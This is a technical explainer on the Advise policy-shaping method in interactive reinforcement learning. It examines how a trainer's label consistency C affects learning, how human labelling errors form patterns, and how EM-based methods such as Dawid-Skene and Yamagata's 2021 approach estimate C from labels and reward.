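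*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this kind of harm in simulations, where methods that assume a positive rate of flipped preferences perform worse because of that assumption. The comparison included several ways of handling bad labels, so it shows that caution about labels can hurt performance but doesn't isolate the effect of the overshoot in robust DPO. In Advise the harm is limited, because a low Ĉ reduces the weight on the labels and leaves the agent to learn from reward, a fallback that a program learning only from human preferences doesn't have.

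## Can one number describe a real trainer?

A single value of C fully describes a trainer only if the trainer's mistakes are random, as they are for most simulated trainers. People make mistakes for reasons, so their errors tend to form patterns. The first test of Advise with human trainers still went well, partly because its design prevented some of these patterns.

### The 2015 study with human trainers

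Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers on campus and showed them five-minute videos of Pac-Man games that the researchers had played. Pac-Man stood still for a moment after each move, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". Everyone judged the same moves. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games on each of two boards, and the finished set of labels influenced its choices from the first game. The researchers set Ĉ to 0.7 without measuring how often the volunteers were right.

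| Source of the labels | Score on board 2 | Score on board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The score is the reward the agent could expect if it always took its most probable action, averaged over the 1,000 games. Human labels added 36 points on board 2 and 59 on board 3, while the simulated trainer added 18 on each. Cederborg and colleagues had predicted that human labels would be useful but worse than simulated ones.

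The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat 30 learning runs with one person's labels as 30 separate observations. But even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 people, the 95% margins would be about 6 and 22 points, smaller than the human trainers' leads over the simulated one, which were 18 and 41 points respectively.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites the study as validating Advise on human trainers. The study shows that human labels help when Ĉ is 0.7. But it tested only that value, so it can't show whether 0.7 was close to the volunteers' true consistency or whether another value would have worked better.

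The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Advise ignores silence, but the agent did better on both boards when the researchers counted it as "right". People may mean silence as approval, but the gain could also come from the moves in the videos, which were better than random ones. For that reason, even made-up feedback worked better when every move was labeled "right" than when every move was labeled "wrong".

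The volunteers also judged mirror images of the same videos under new instructions. The researchers told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and asked them to criticise any move that could have been better and praise a move only when they were sure it was the best. These instructions were closer to Advise's definition of a correct label than the open-ended ones, but the scores fell to about the level of the simulated trainer. The drop may have come from the stricter standard, or just from the agent receiving less praise. Either way, a C measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

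### Several good moves

The simulated trainer compared each move with a single policy that always won, and it labelled every departure from that policy "wrong". When Cederborg and colleagues examined the labels in detail, they found that some of the moves labelled wrong belonged to other ways of winning. The labels were sound where only one move made sense, for example when a single move would escape the ghost. The human trainers, by contrast, could approve of several good strategies.

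This explanation is plausible, but the study had no second simulated trainer that accepted every winning move. The simulated trainer gave no labels for moves it had never seen in its own training, so the two sets of labels may also have differed in size.

The formula in this study evaluates each action separately. At Ĉ = 0.7, three "right" labels multiply a move's weight by 1.85 relative to an unlabelled move, while three "wrong" labels cut it to about a seventh. An overly strict trainer who mislabels a winning move as "wrong" therefore does more harm than one who fails to label it "right".

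Even if the trainer's judgement stays the same, C depends on whether several moves can count as optimal and on how often the agent tries each one. Suppose that half of the states have two equally good moves out of four, and the agent tries all four equally often. If only one of the good moves counts as optimal, a trainer who accepts only that move is always correct. If both count, the same labels are correct 87.5% of the time. If the agent instead always picks one of the good moves at random, the figure drops to 75%, because the good move that the trainer rejects comes up more often.

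In 2013, a NIPS reviewer asked what would happen if a trainer wavered between two optimal actions. Griffith and colleagues replied that both would still become more likely than the bad actions, "just more slowly", and that they had assumed people would choose one action far more often than the other. Their reply holds for a trainer who praises both. With four actions and Ĉ = 0.8, one "right" label for each good action gives the two a combined probability of 80% under the single-optimum formula, compared with 84% for one action that receives both labels. But if the trainer praises one action and criticises the other, then reverses those labels the next day, both net label counts return to zero, and the formula gives the good actions the same probability as actions the trainer has never judged.

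### Repeated mistakes

Advise treats the errors in separate labels as independent. This assumption fits the noisy channel Griffith and colleagues assumed, but not a trainer who misunderstands a move. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who once misjudges an action in a particular state may be more likely to misjudge it there again.

When two actions look equally good and a trainer with C = 0.8 calls one of them "right" five times, Advise multiplies the odds by 4 for each label. This gives odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9% confidence. But if the trainer formed one opinion and repeated it, the last four labels add no information. The opinion has an 80% chance of being correct, so confidence should still be 80%.

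Most trainers probably fall in between. The table adds a trainer who has a 10% chance of holding a fixed opinion about the action and otherwise judges it afresh each time. Each entry is the probability that the praised action is the better one, calculated at C = 0.8.

| Identical "right" labels | Independent errors (Advise) | 10% chance of a fixed opinion | Certainly a fixed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
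| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 92% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 95% | 80% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 82% | 80% |

In the third column, confidence peaks at four labels and then falls. A trainer who judged afresh each time, with a 20% error rate, would have only a 1.2% chance of praising even the better action 20 times in a row. Such a run suggests a fixed opinion, so the repeated labels add little evidence, although Advise treats them as overwhelming evidence.

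Lowering Ĉ can correct this for only one specific number of labels. At Ĉ = 0.57, five identical labels give the correct 80%. But a single label gives only 57% when it should also give 80%, and a hundred labels make the agent almost certain again.

Fixed opinions also break the guarantee that enough labels will lead to the optimal policy. If 20% of a trainer's opinions are wrong and never change, more labels make the agent more confident in those errors, and it has to rely on its reward to overcome them.

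### Different error rates for praise and criticism

Advise assumes that trainers recognise good and bad actions equally well. A generous trainer might praise 95% of the optimal moves and 35% of the others. If half of the labelled moves are optimal, 80% of this trainer's labels are correct. But a "right" multiplies a move's odds of being optimal by only 0.95/0.35, or 2.7, while a "wrong" divides them by 0.65/0.05, or 13. With Ĉ = 0.8, Advise uses a factor of 4 for both labels.

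If a trainer praises a move once and criticizes it once, Advise treats the two labels as cancelling out. The correct calculation divides the odds that the move is good by almost 5, because criticism from a trainer who praises so readily is strong evidence against the move.

The overall C also shifts as the agent learns, even if the trainer's habits stay the same. It is 72.5% when a quarter of the labelled moves are optimal and 92% when nine in ten are, because this trainer is better at recognising good moves than bad ones.

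In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues recorded labels from ten people in Mountain Car, a task where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. On average, 66% of the labels were positive. The researchers treated any share above 50% as a bias towards praise, but that benchmark fits only if about half of the labelled actions were correct.

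*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that yes-or-no labels were 48% accurate in an earlier human trial of the same task, even though the participants had been told the solution before they started. People who recommended an action instead were right 95% of the time. Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow responses caused much of the difference. Participants had half a second per step, and a late "wrong" gets applied to the agent's next action, which may be a good one, while a late recommendation to go left usually still applies one step later.

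A C of 0.48 would make Advise ignore these trainers almost completely, although they knew the task. If late labels are the cause, assigning each label to a slightly earlier action would be a better remedy. The 2015 volunteers largely avoided this problem because the Pac-Man videos paused after each move, which gave them time to respond.

### Change over time

Trainers may learn the task as they go or lose concentration. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) lists changing knowledge and shifting goals among the traits that a realistic simulated trainer could include, though its demonstration varies only the accuracy and frequency of advice.

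Suppose a novice trainer's labels have C = 0.6 at first and 0.9 later. The trainer calls a move "wrong" three times early on and "right" twice after improving. The early criticism divides the odds by 1.5³, about 3.4, and the later praise multiplies them by 9², or 81. Together the labels should multiply the odds by 24, strongly in favour of the move.

Advise keeps only the net label count, which is −1. With Ĉ at the average value of 0.75, it divides the odds by 3. Updating Ĉ to the trainer's current consistency of 0.9 makes matters worse, because Advise applies the new value to the old labels as well and divides the odds by 9. To benefit from a changing estimate, the agent would need to store each label with the weight that was right when the trainer gave it.

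### Step-by-step shaping

Sometimes a trainer changes the labels on purpose. A 2013 reviewer described how psychologists teach a rat to pull a chain. They first reward it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The reviewer worried that Advise would treat such expert training as "systematically inconsistent".

Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels would guide exploration while the agent learned from reward, and that the learned policy should produce the right behaviour once the shaping stopped. This can work if the reward separates the actions clearly enough, but Advise never discards old praise. Under the single-optimum formula, ten outdated "right" labels at Ĉ = 0.8 still offset a gap of 21 points between two Q-values when τ is 1.5. Under the separate formula, old praise can at most double an action's weight, so it can offset a gap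 of only about 1 point against an unlabelled action.

People without professional training change their labels in a similar way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. For the first two rounds, each participant's dog behaved badly, acceptably or well. In the third round, every dog took the acceptable route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. Participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

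The typical label for the same step from the same position changed from positive to negative. Since the route wasn't optimal, praise for the step counts as a mistake under Advise's definition. At least half of the people with a bad dog praised the step, while at least half of those with a better dog criticised it. C for this step therefore depends on how the learner has behaved. The 2015 study couldn't reveal this effect because the volunteers finished labelling before the agent started learning.

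MacGlashan and colleagues propose a different model, in which a label reflects how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points, the middle one gets praise (+5) while the agent usually takes the worst action, and criticism (−5) once it usually takes the best. An agent that uses this model can learn from the change from praise to criticism, which would count as an error in Advise.

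### What a better value can repair

As long as Ĉ stays above one half, changing it affects how much the labels count but not which action they favour. A better value can therefore correct for a trainer whose random errors are more or less frequent than the agent assumed, and a value below one half can let the agent learn from a trainer who is usually wrong. If repeated opinions make the agent too confident, a lower Ĉ helps, but the right value changes with every repetition. Counting a repeated opinion only once would address the cause. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that does nearly this. It stores one piece of advice per state, follows it 80% of the time at first, and relies on it less with each episode.

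The other patterns can put the wrong action on top, so they need a different model:

- A generous or harsh trainer needs separate error rates for good and bad actions.
- A trainer whose skill changes needs labels that keep their original weights.
- Step-by-step shaping needs a model that takes the agent's own behaviour into account.
- A trainer who rejects some winning moves needs a model that treats "wrong" as "not my choice" instead of "not optimal".

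Even without such a model, lowering Ĉ limits the damage by giving reward more influence. At Ĉ = 0.55, the ten outdated labels offset a gap of 3 points instead of 21. But a correct label loses the same share of its influence and offsets 0.3 points instead of 2.1.

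## Why does estimating consistency require the agent's own experience?

If the right Ĉ depends on the trainer, the agent needs more than the trainer's labels to estimate it. From labels alone, the agent can determine only how far C is from one half, not whether C is above or below it, and an agent that gets the side wrong interprets every label backwards. For an agent with a single unknown trainer, the best additional evidence is usually what the agent has learned from reward.

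### What repeated labels reveal

Suppose a trainer labels the same action in the same state twice, with independent errors. The two labels match if both are correct or both are wrong, which happens with probability

C² + (1−C)²

Two repeated labels match with probability C² + (1 − C)². This is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 at C = 0.8, and the same at C = 0.2. Solving for C from the share R of repeated labels that match gives |2C − 1| = √(2R − 1). For R = 0.68 the right-hand side is 0.6, so C is either 0.8 or 0.2.

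Collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish C from 1 − C. If each action has even odds of being optimal, replacing C with 1 − C and swapping "optimal" and "not optimal" for every action leaves the probability of any set of labels unchanged. A program that starts out assigning 90% probability to C = 0.8 and 10% to C = 0.2 will assign the same probabilities after a million labels.

Even the estimated distance from one half is reliable only if the independence assumption holds. A trainer with fixed opinions always repeats the same label, so R is 1 and the formula gives a C of 1 or 0, although a fifth of those opinions may be wrong.

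### Error rates without an answer key

Medical statisticians faced a similar problem long before Advise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of individual observers of a patient when nobody knows the true answer. Its method, expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", alternates between two steps. It uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each patient, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

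When the same procedure is applied to one trainer who has labelled many actions twice, with 68% of the pairs matching, the result depends on the starting estimate. Starting from Ĉ = 0.6, the first round gives 0.63 and the eighth gives 0.795, close to the true 0.8. Starting from 0.4, the first round gives 0.37 and the estimate ends up near 0.2. Starting from exactly 0.5, the estimate never changes.

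Adding trainers improves the estimate of how far each trainer's C is from one half. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald, 2016) estimates workers' reliability from the correlations within groups of three. If two trainers make independent errors and their labels match a fraction m of the time, then 2m − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1). Three trainers give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three distances. For example, trainers with C = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 match each other 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, but trainers with C = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 do too, so match rates alone can't distinguish the two groups.

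Bonald proves that the smallest possible worst-case error depends on the three most informative workers and on the average reliability of all workers. The average matters because if the workers are right more often than not, there is a reason to choose one solution over its mirror image. That reason is missing when there is only one trainer.

The 1979 method is still in use. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several language models label the same items and each may have its own systematic bias.

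### Assuming that trainers are usually right

The simplest way to choose between two mirror-image solutions is to assume one of them. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its search from error rates at which every annotator is almost always correct, which keeps the search close to the solution in which the labels mean what they appear to mean. This starting point also led to a better fit on held-out data than the best of 30 random starts. That gain must come from a better search, because the two mirror-image solutions fit equally well.

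Erskine and colleagues build the assumption into a prior for C equivalent to having seen 90 correct labels and 10 incorrect ones. This prior suits most trainers, but it takes the most labels to correct for the trainers who make estimation necessary. One of their simulated trainers has C = 0.3. Even if the agent could check every label perfectly, it would need 200 labels from that trainer to bring the average estimate down to 0.5.

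### Counting how often the trainer says "right"

Advise's assumption of a single optimal action provides another clue. If p is the share of labelled actions that are optimal, the share of "right" labels is

pC + (1−p)(1−C)

With four actions labelled equally often, p is 0.25. A trainer with C = 0.8 says "right" 35% of the time, and one with C = 0.2 says it 65% of the time, so a trainer who mostly criticises is probably the reliable one. With two actions, p is 0.5 and both trainers say "right" half the time.

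However, p rises as the agent improves. The last column of this table shows what an agent would conclude about the trainer with C = 0.8 if it kept assuming that only a quarter of its actions were optimal.

| Optimal share of labelled actions | "Right" labels at C = 0.8 | "Right" labels at C = 0.2 | Estimate of C for the first trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 65% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
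| 70% | 62% | 38% | 0.26 |
| 90% | 74% | 26% | 0.02 |

The trainer hasn't changed, but the agent ends up treating good labels as almost always wrong. To avoid this, the agent would have to know how often it picks the optimal action, which is a fact about its own experience.

A trainer's habits can also distort the estimate. The generous trainer from the previous section praises 95% of optimal moves and 35% of the others. If a quarter of the moves are optimal, this trainer says "right" half the time, so the formula estimates C = 0.5, although 72.5% of the labels are correct.

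The pattern of labels within one state is more reliable evidence, because it doesn't depend on how often the agent takes each action. If each of four actions has one label, and one is "right" and three are "wrong", the pattern is 6.2 times as likely at C = 0.8 as at C = 0.2. Two such states make it 38 times as likely. But this method requires labels on most of the actions in a state, including bad ones that an improving agent rarely tries. It also can't distinguish C = 0.8 from C = 0.2 if two of the four actions are tied for best, because reversing every label in "two good, two bad" gives "two good, two bad" again.

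### Comparing labels with the agent's own judgement

Reward gives the agent a second opinion that doesn't come from the trainer. After each label, the agent can check whether it matches its own judgement, based on reward alone, of whether the action was optimal. Let q be the probability that this judgement is correct. If the agent's errors are independent of the trainer's, the two match when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

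A = qC + (1−q)(1−C)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more revealing form:

A − ½ = (2q − 1)(C − ½)

As long as the agent does better than chance (q above one half), A lies on the same side of one half as C. That settles the question the labels couldn't. But A is closer to one half than C is, by a factor of 2q − 1, so an agent that uses the raw agreement rate as its estimate will underrate good trainers and overrate bad ones. Solving for C removes this bias:

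C = (A − (1−q)) / (2q − 1)

The correction divides by 2q − 1, so it also magnifies random error in A. The last column of the next table gives the number of independent labels needed to estimate C with a standard error of 0.05 when the true C is 0.8 and the agent knows q.

| q | A at C = 0.8 | A at C = 0.2 | Correction multiplies errors by | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined | no number is enough |
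| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 10 | about 10,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 5 | about 2,500 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 2.5 | about 590 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.25 | about 120 |

In practice the agent doesn't know q either. For a trainer with C = 0.8, an agent that believes its judgement is 90% accurate when the truth is 70% observes A = 0.62 and estimates C as 0.65. If it believes its accuracy is 70% when the truth is 90%, it observes A = 0.74 and estimates C as 1.1, which isn't a valid probability. If its judgement is actually worse than chance, as it can be when the reward is wrong, its estimate of C falls on the wrong side of 0.5.

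Repeated labels can help estimate the trainer's consistency, C. If 68% of repeated labels match, |2C − 1| is 0.6. If the agreement rate between the trainer and the agent is 0.62, then (2q − 1)(2C − 1) is 0.24. Dividing gives 2q − 1 = 0.4, so q is 0.7, provided that the agent is better than chance. The agent's experience then only has to show whether C is above or below 0.5. However, this method needs a trainer who judges afresh each time, because a trainer with fixed opinions repeats the same labels, which makes |2C − 1| look like 1.

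The agent's judgement also has to be independent of the trainer's. If both judge a good move to be bad because of the same unlucky outcome, the trainer looks more reliable than is justified. Comparing the labels with the combined policy would be a worse mistake, because that policy already includes them and they would be checked partly against themselves.

The same issue comes up in ordinary data labelling. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a variant of Dawid and Skene's method that treats a classifier as one more annotator, much as the agent's judgement is treated here. But a classifier trained on the annotators' labels can inherit their mistakes. If most of them had reversed the labels, the classifier would learn to do the same. The agent's reward comes from the game, so a trainer can't reverse it, although criticism can still keep the agent from trying an action and learning its value.

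### The timing problem

At the start of training, the Q-values are usually all equal, so the agent has no useful judgement to compare with a label. In Pac-Man, the agent gets nearly all its reward when it clears the board or meets the ghost, and Q-learning passes this information back one step at a time. The estimate of C is therefore poorest in the early games, when a trainer could help most. By the time q reaches 0.9, 120 labels are enough for a good estimate, but the agent can already find most of the right moves without them.

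With four actions, an untrained agent could reach q = 0.75 by judging every action "not optimal". This wouldn't solve the problem, because the agreement rate would then be the share of "wrong" labels, which is misleading once the agent starts to improve.

An agent that uses the raw agreement rate starts with an estimate near 0.5, however consistent the trainer is. At q = 0.55, the estimate Ĉ for a trainer with C = 0.8 averages 0.53. Each label then has a weight of 0.12 instead of 1.39, so about twelve labels have the effect that one should have. When the estimate is this close to 0.5, policy shaping is almost identical to Q-learning, as Cederborg and colleagues note, so the bias mostly wastes early labels.

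Correcting the bias at this stage can be worse than leaving it alone. Suppose the agent has compared 100 labels with its own judgement at q = 0.55. The expected agreement rate is 0.53, with a standard error of 0.05, so there is about a 27% chance that the observed rate falls below one half, which puts both the raw and corrected estimates on the wrong side. An observed rate of 0.47 gives a raw label weight of −0.12, which pushes the agent slightly in the wrong direction. The corrected estimate is 0.2, which gives a weight of −1.39, so the agent reverses a good trainer's labels at full strength.

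The consistency estimate should stay close to its starting value until the agent has learned something from reward. Yamagata and colleagues partly achieve this by giving estimates more weight in states where the Q-values are large. Starting from a prior that favours high consistency avoids the slow start, but the agent then obeys a bad trainer while it is still unable to recognise one.

The early labels remain useful despite the delay, because Advise applies the current Ĉ to old labels too. When the estimate rises from 0.53 to 0.8, every label collected so far gains its proper weight at once. But by then the agent has already played its earlier games with little help from the trainer.

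### Learning what feedback means without a reward

Some systems work out both the task and the meaning of the feedback without any reward, but they need other information in its place, usually a list of possible tasks. *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames*, a thesis on teaching robots, explains the idea with a maze that has treasure behind one of its doors. An old man who knows the right door gives directions at every junction, but in a language the visitor doesn't speak. For each door, the visitor can work out what the man's words would have to mean if they were directions to that door. The right door is the one that gives the words the most consistent meanings.

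*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) uses a T-shaped world to show that consistency alone may not be enough. The goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar, and the user responds to each move with a signal meaning "correct" or "incorrect", but the agent doesn't know which signal is which. If it moves only along the crossbar, one kind of signal follows moves to the left and the other follows moves to the right. Either the goal is on the left and the first kind means "correct", or the goal is on the right and the first kind means "incorrect". This is the same symmetry as between C and 1 − C.

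The agent can resolve this ambiguity by moving up and down the trunk. Going up is correct for both goals, so the signal that follows must mean "correct". The agent can then return to the crossbar and find out where the goal is. Moving only along the trunk or only along the crossbar is not enough, so Grizou and colleagues have the agent choose actions that reduce its uncertainty about the task and the signals together.

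Grizou and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible goals, using artificial signals and recordings of brain activity from people watching a device make correct and incorrect moves. For each goal, the program trained a classifier on the signal meanings that the goal implied, then checked how well the classifier predicted signals left out of training. In all the experiments with artificial signals, the program identified the wrong goal only nine times. When the signals were so noisy that even a calibrated classifier was right only 50–60% of the time, it failed to identify a goal within 500 steps. The researchers set the user's own error rate to 0.1 instead of having the program estimate it.

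*Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) describes an earlier system that relied on some words with known meanings. Lopes's *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a scenario in which a robot has to learn which object to pick up and where to take it. The robot begins with eight known symbols and eight unknown ones, and uses the known symbols to work out the task, how the teacher gives feedback, and what some of the unknown symbols mean.

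The agent may also not know what a trainer's silence means. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), classified 227 sessions in which people trained a virtual dog. In 125 of them, the trainer usually praised correct moves and usually stayed silent after mistakes, so silence implied a mistake. In six, the trainer usually punished mistakes and stayed silent after correct moves, so silence implied approval.

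*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm that infers how a trainer tends to give feedback while it learns the task. The algorithm assumes that explicit labels are wrong less than half the time, so it can treat praise as evidence that an action was right and criticism as evidence that it was wrong. It interprets silence using the actions it has already learned. With a simulated trainer who mostly gave praise, it needed 69 steps on average to identify the intended policy, compared with 65 for a version that knew the trainer's habit in advance. A version that assumed equally frequent praise and criticism took 153 steps, and one that assumed mostly criticism failed in most runs.

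With human trainers, the algorithm was no faster than the version that assumed balanced feedback until the dog had learned at least three quarters of the correct responses. But the dog went on to learn all of them in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% with the other version. The algorithm also couldn't interpret silence until explicit labels had taught it some of the correct actions.

A robot that does receive reward can use it to interpret instructions as well as labels. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, by Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, a robot uses a predefined reward function and a teacher's evaluations to learn what the teacher's undefined instruction signals mean. It uses those signals as guidance while it is still learning the task.

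## How does the 2021 method estimate consistency from experience?

Yamagata and colleagues presented their method at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2021. It starts with Ĉ at 0.5 and adjusts it while the agent plays, using only the labels and what the agent has learned from reward. It estimates the trainer's consistency separately for each state-action pair, then averages these estimates over the pairs that the agent visits. The separate estimates are very crude, often close to 0 or 1, so the method relies mostly on the averaging.

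### The two update formulas

Suppose a trainer has called one action in one state "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the agent knew that the action was optimal, it could estimate C as the share of "right" labels, u/(u+v). If it knew that the action was not optimal, it would use the share of "wrong" labels instead. Because the agent doesn't know whether the action is optimal, Yamagata and colleagues use expectation-maximization, an iterative procedure that Dawid and Skene applied to medical observers.

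The expectation step computes the probability p that action a is optimal, given the current estimate c for this pair:

p = E(a) · c^Δ(a) · (1−c)^(sum of Δ(j) over all other actions j) / Z

E is the experience policy, and Z is the sum of the same expression over all actions in the state. This is the single-optimum formula multiplied by E, so p is also the probability that an Advise agent would take the action if it assumed a consistency of c.

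The maximization step then re-estimates c as the expected share of correct labels:

c ← (p · u + (1−p) · v) / (u + v)

The program repeats the two steps until c stops changing or it reaches a maximum number of passes.

At the starting value of c = 0.5, the labels have no weight, so p equals E(a). The first pass therefore gives

c = (E(a) · u + (1−E(a)) · v) / (u + v)

which is a soft version of the agreement rate. Instead of deciding whether the action was optimal and counting the labels that match, the agent counts each "right" label as a match with probability E(a) and each "wrong" label as a match with probability 1 − E(a). If the experience policy gives an action 60%, and the trainer has called it "right" four times and "wrong" once, the first estimate is (0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 1)/5 = 0.56.

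### What further passes do to one label

The later passes use the labels twice. A higher c makes the agent more confident that a praised action is optimal, and this confidence raises c again. The table shows how the estimate changes for one state-action pair when the trainer hasn't labelled any other action in that state.

| Pass | One "right", E = 0.60 | One "right", E = 0.25 | Four "right" and one "wrong", E = 0.60 | Four "right" and one "wrong", E = 0.25 |
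|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

With a single "right" label, each pass multiplies the odds c/(1−c) by E/(1−E). Over repeated passes, the estimate converges to 1 when E is 0.6, because the factor is 1.5, and to 0 when E is 0.25, because the factor is one third.

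This follows from the method itself, not from a programming error. Expectation-maximization searches for the value of C that makes the observed labels most probable, and the probability of one "right" label is E · C + (1−E)(1−C). With E = 0.6, this probability rises linearly from 0.4 at C = 0 to 0.6 at C = 1. The label is only 1.5 times as probable from a perfect trainer as from a perfectly wrong one, but the method reports only the value of C that maximizes this probability, which is 1.

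Mixed labels keep the estimate away from the extremes, because c always lies between the shares of "right" and "wrong" labels. But the same five labels give 0.79 or 0.20, depending on whether the agent's experience favours the action. If the trainer has labelled only one action in the state, and more often "right" than "wrong", the dividing line is always E = 0.5.

The 50% threshold is awkward when there are more than two actions. Suppose an agent gives its favourite action a 40% probability of being optimal and the other three 20% each. The agent has a clear preference, but its favourite is still more likely to be suboptimal than optimal. If the trainer praises the favourite, the estimate for that pair goes to 0, even though the trainer and the agent agree on the best action. Two equally good actions cause a similar problem, because neither can have more than half of the probability.

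The number of passes matters when E is close to one half. In the worked example with Q-values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agent gave "up" a probability of 52.3%. With a single "right" label on "up", the estimate reaches 0.71 after ten passes and 0.99 after fifty. Yamagata and colleagues don't give the maximum number of passes they used. A low maximum would keep these estimates closer to the soft agreement rate, which is arguably a better summary of such weak evidence.

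### When other actions also have labels

The group's earlier method, in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, used the same maximization step but a simpler expectation step, which considered only the labels on the action in question and compared E(a) · c^Δ(a) with (1−E(a)) · (1−c)^Δ(a). The trainers were classifiers that used room sensors and cameras to give feedback on which measurements a wearable device should compute. The device had only two actions, so an untrained agent gave each a probability of 50%, and the estimate stayed at 0.5 until the agent had learned something.

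The expectation step in the 2021 version also uses the labels on the other actions. Because the method assumes that only one action is optimal, p falls if the trainer has praised another action many times and c is above one half. But the maximization step still uses only the labels on the action being evaluated, and this mismatch can stop the procedure from converging.

Suppose the agent gives the first of two actions a probability of 60%, and the trainer has labeled the first "right" once and the second "right" three times. The successive estimates for the first action are 0.5, 0.60, 0.40, 0.77, 0.12 and 0.99, and they keep swinging between values near 0 and near 1. When c is high, the three labels on the second action make the first look bad, so its one "right" label looks like a mistake and c falls. When c is low, the same three labels count against the second action, so the first looks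 good again and c rises. The final value therefore depends on whether the maximum number of passes is odd or even. This swinging may be why the 2021 version has a maximum, which the 2019 procedure did not.

These calculations use one c for all the actions in a state. The published formula gives each of the other actions its own c, but c is undefined for an action without labels, because the maximization step would divide zero by zero. If c stayed at 0.5 for those actions, a single "right" label with E = 0.6 would move the estimate to 0.67 rather than 1.

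### Averaging over the agent's visits

A trainer with C = 0.8 should have a pair estimate near 1 about four times out of five, provided that the agent judges actions well and most pairs have a single label. The average is then about right even though hardly any single estimate is. Each time the agent visits a pair, it moves its overall estimate towards that pair's c:

Ĉ ← Ĉ + α · (c − Ĉ)

The learning rate α (separate from the one in Q-learning) depends on how precise the new estimate is compared with the existing average. If λ_new is the precision of c and λ is the precision of Ĉ, then

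α = λ_new / (λ_new + λ)

Precision here means one divided by the expected squared error. Yamagata and colleagues derive the rule by choosing the α that minimizes the squared error of the updated average, assuming that the errors in c and Ĉ are independent. In practice they aren't quite independent, because an agent that returns to the same pair reuses the same labels and much the same Q-values. A mistaken label on a frequently visited move therefore enters the average many times.

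The agent can't measure the true precision, so it uses a stand-in:

λ_new = (sum of |Q(s,b)| over all actions b) × (number of labels in the state)

Only the relative sizes of the λ values matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves α unchanged. The first factor is meant to reflect how much the agent has learned about the state, and the second to reflect how much feedback the trainer has given on it.

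In Pac-Man, for example, this reduces the influence of early estimates. All the Q-values start near zero, and the agent's Q-learning rate is 0.05. One ordinary move, which costs 1 point, changes a Q-value from 0 to −0.05, while a move that wins 500 points changes it to about 25. With the same number of labels, an estimate from a state with the 500-point move gets about 500 times as much weight as one from a state with only the ordinary move. If the average so far comes entirely from states with only ordinary moves, the first estimate from a state with a 500-point move makes α about 0.91 and replaces nine tenths of the average.

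This treatment is appropriate for the early estimates. An untrained agent gives each of four moves a 25% probability, so a pair's estimate goes to 0 if its label is "right" and to 1 if its label is "wrong". The average would then be close to the share of "wrong" labels, which depends on how often the agent takes good moves.

But the weighting reduces the influence of these estimates only once better ones arrive. Yamagata and colleagues let λ start at zero or at a small positive number. If it starts at zero, α is 1 at the first labelled visit with any nonzero Q-value, and Ĉ jumps from 0.5 to that pair's c, which may be close to 0. In that case, the agent would reverse the trainer's labels at nearly full strength because of one label. A positive starting value keeps Ĉ near 0.5 for longer. The first estimate from a winning or losing state can cause a similar jump, because it also nearly replaces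 the average.

After each update, the agent also updates the precision of the average:

λ ← 0.98 · λ + λ_new

The decay factor of 0.98 stops λ from growing until Ĉ barely changes. This lets Ĉ follow changes in a trainer's consistency, and it also compensates for the rough stand-in for precision. If all visits have equal weight, λ levels off at 50 times λ_new and α at 1/51, or about 2%, so the last few dozen visits dominate the estimate.

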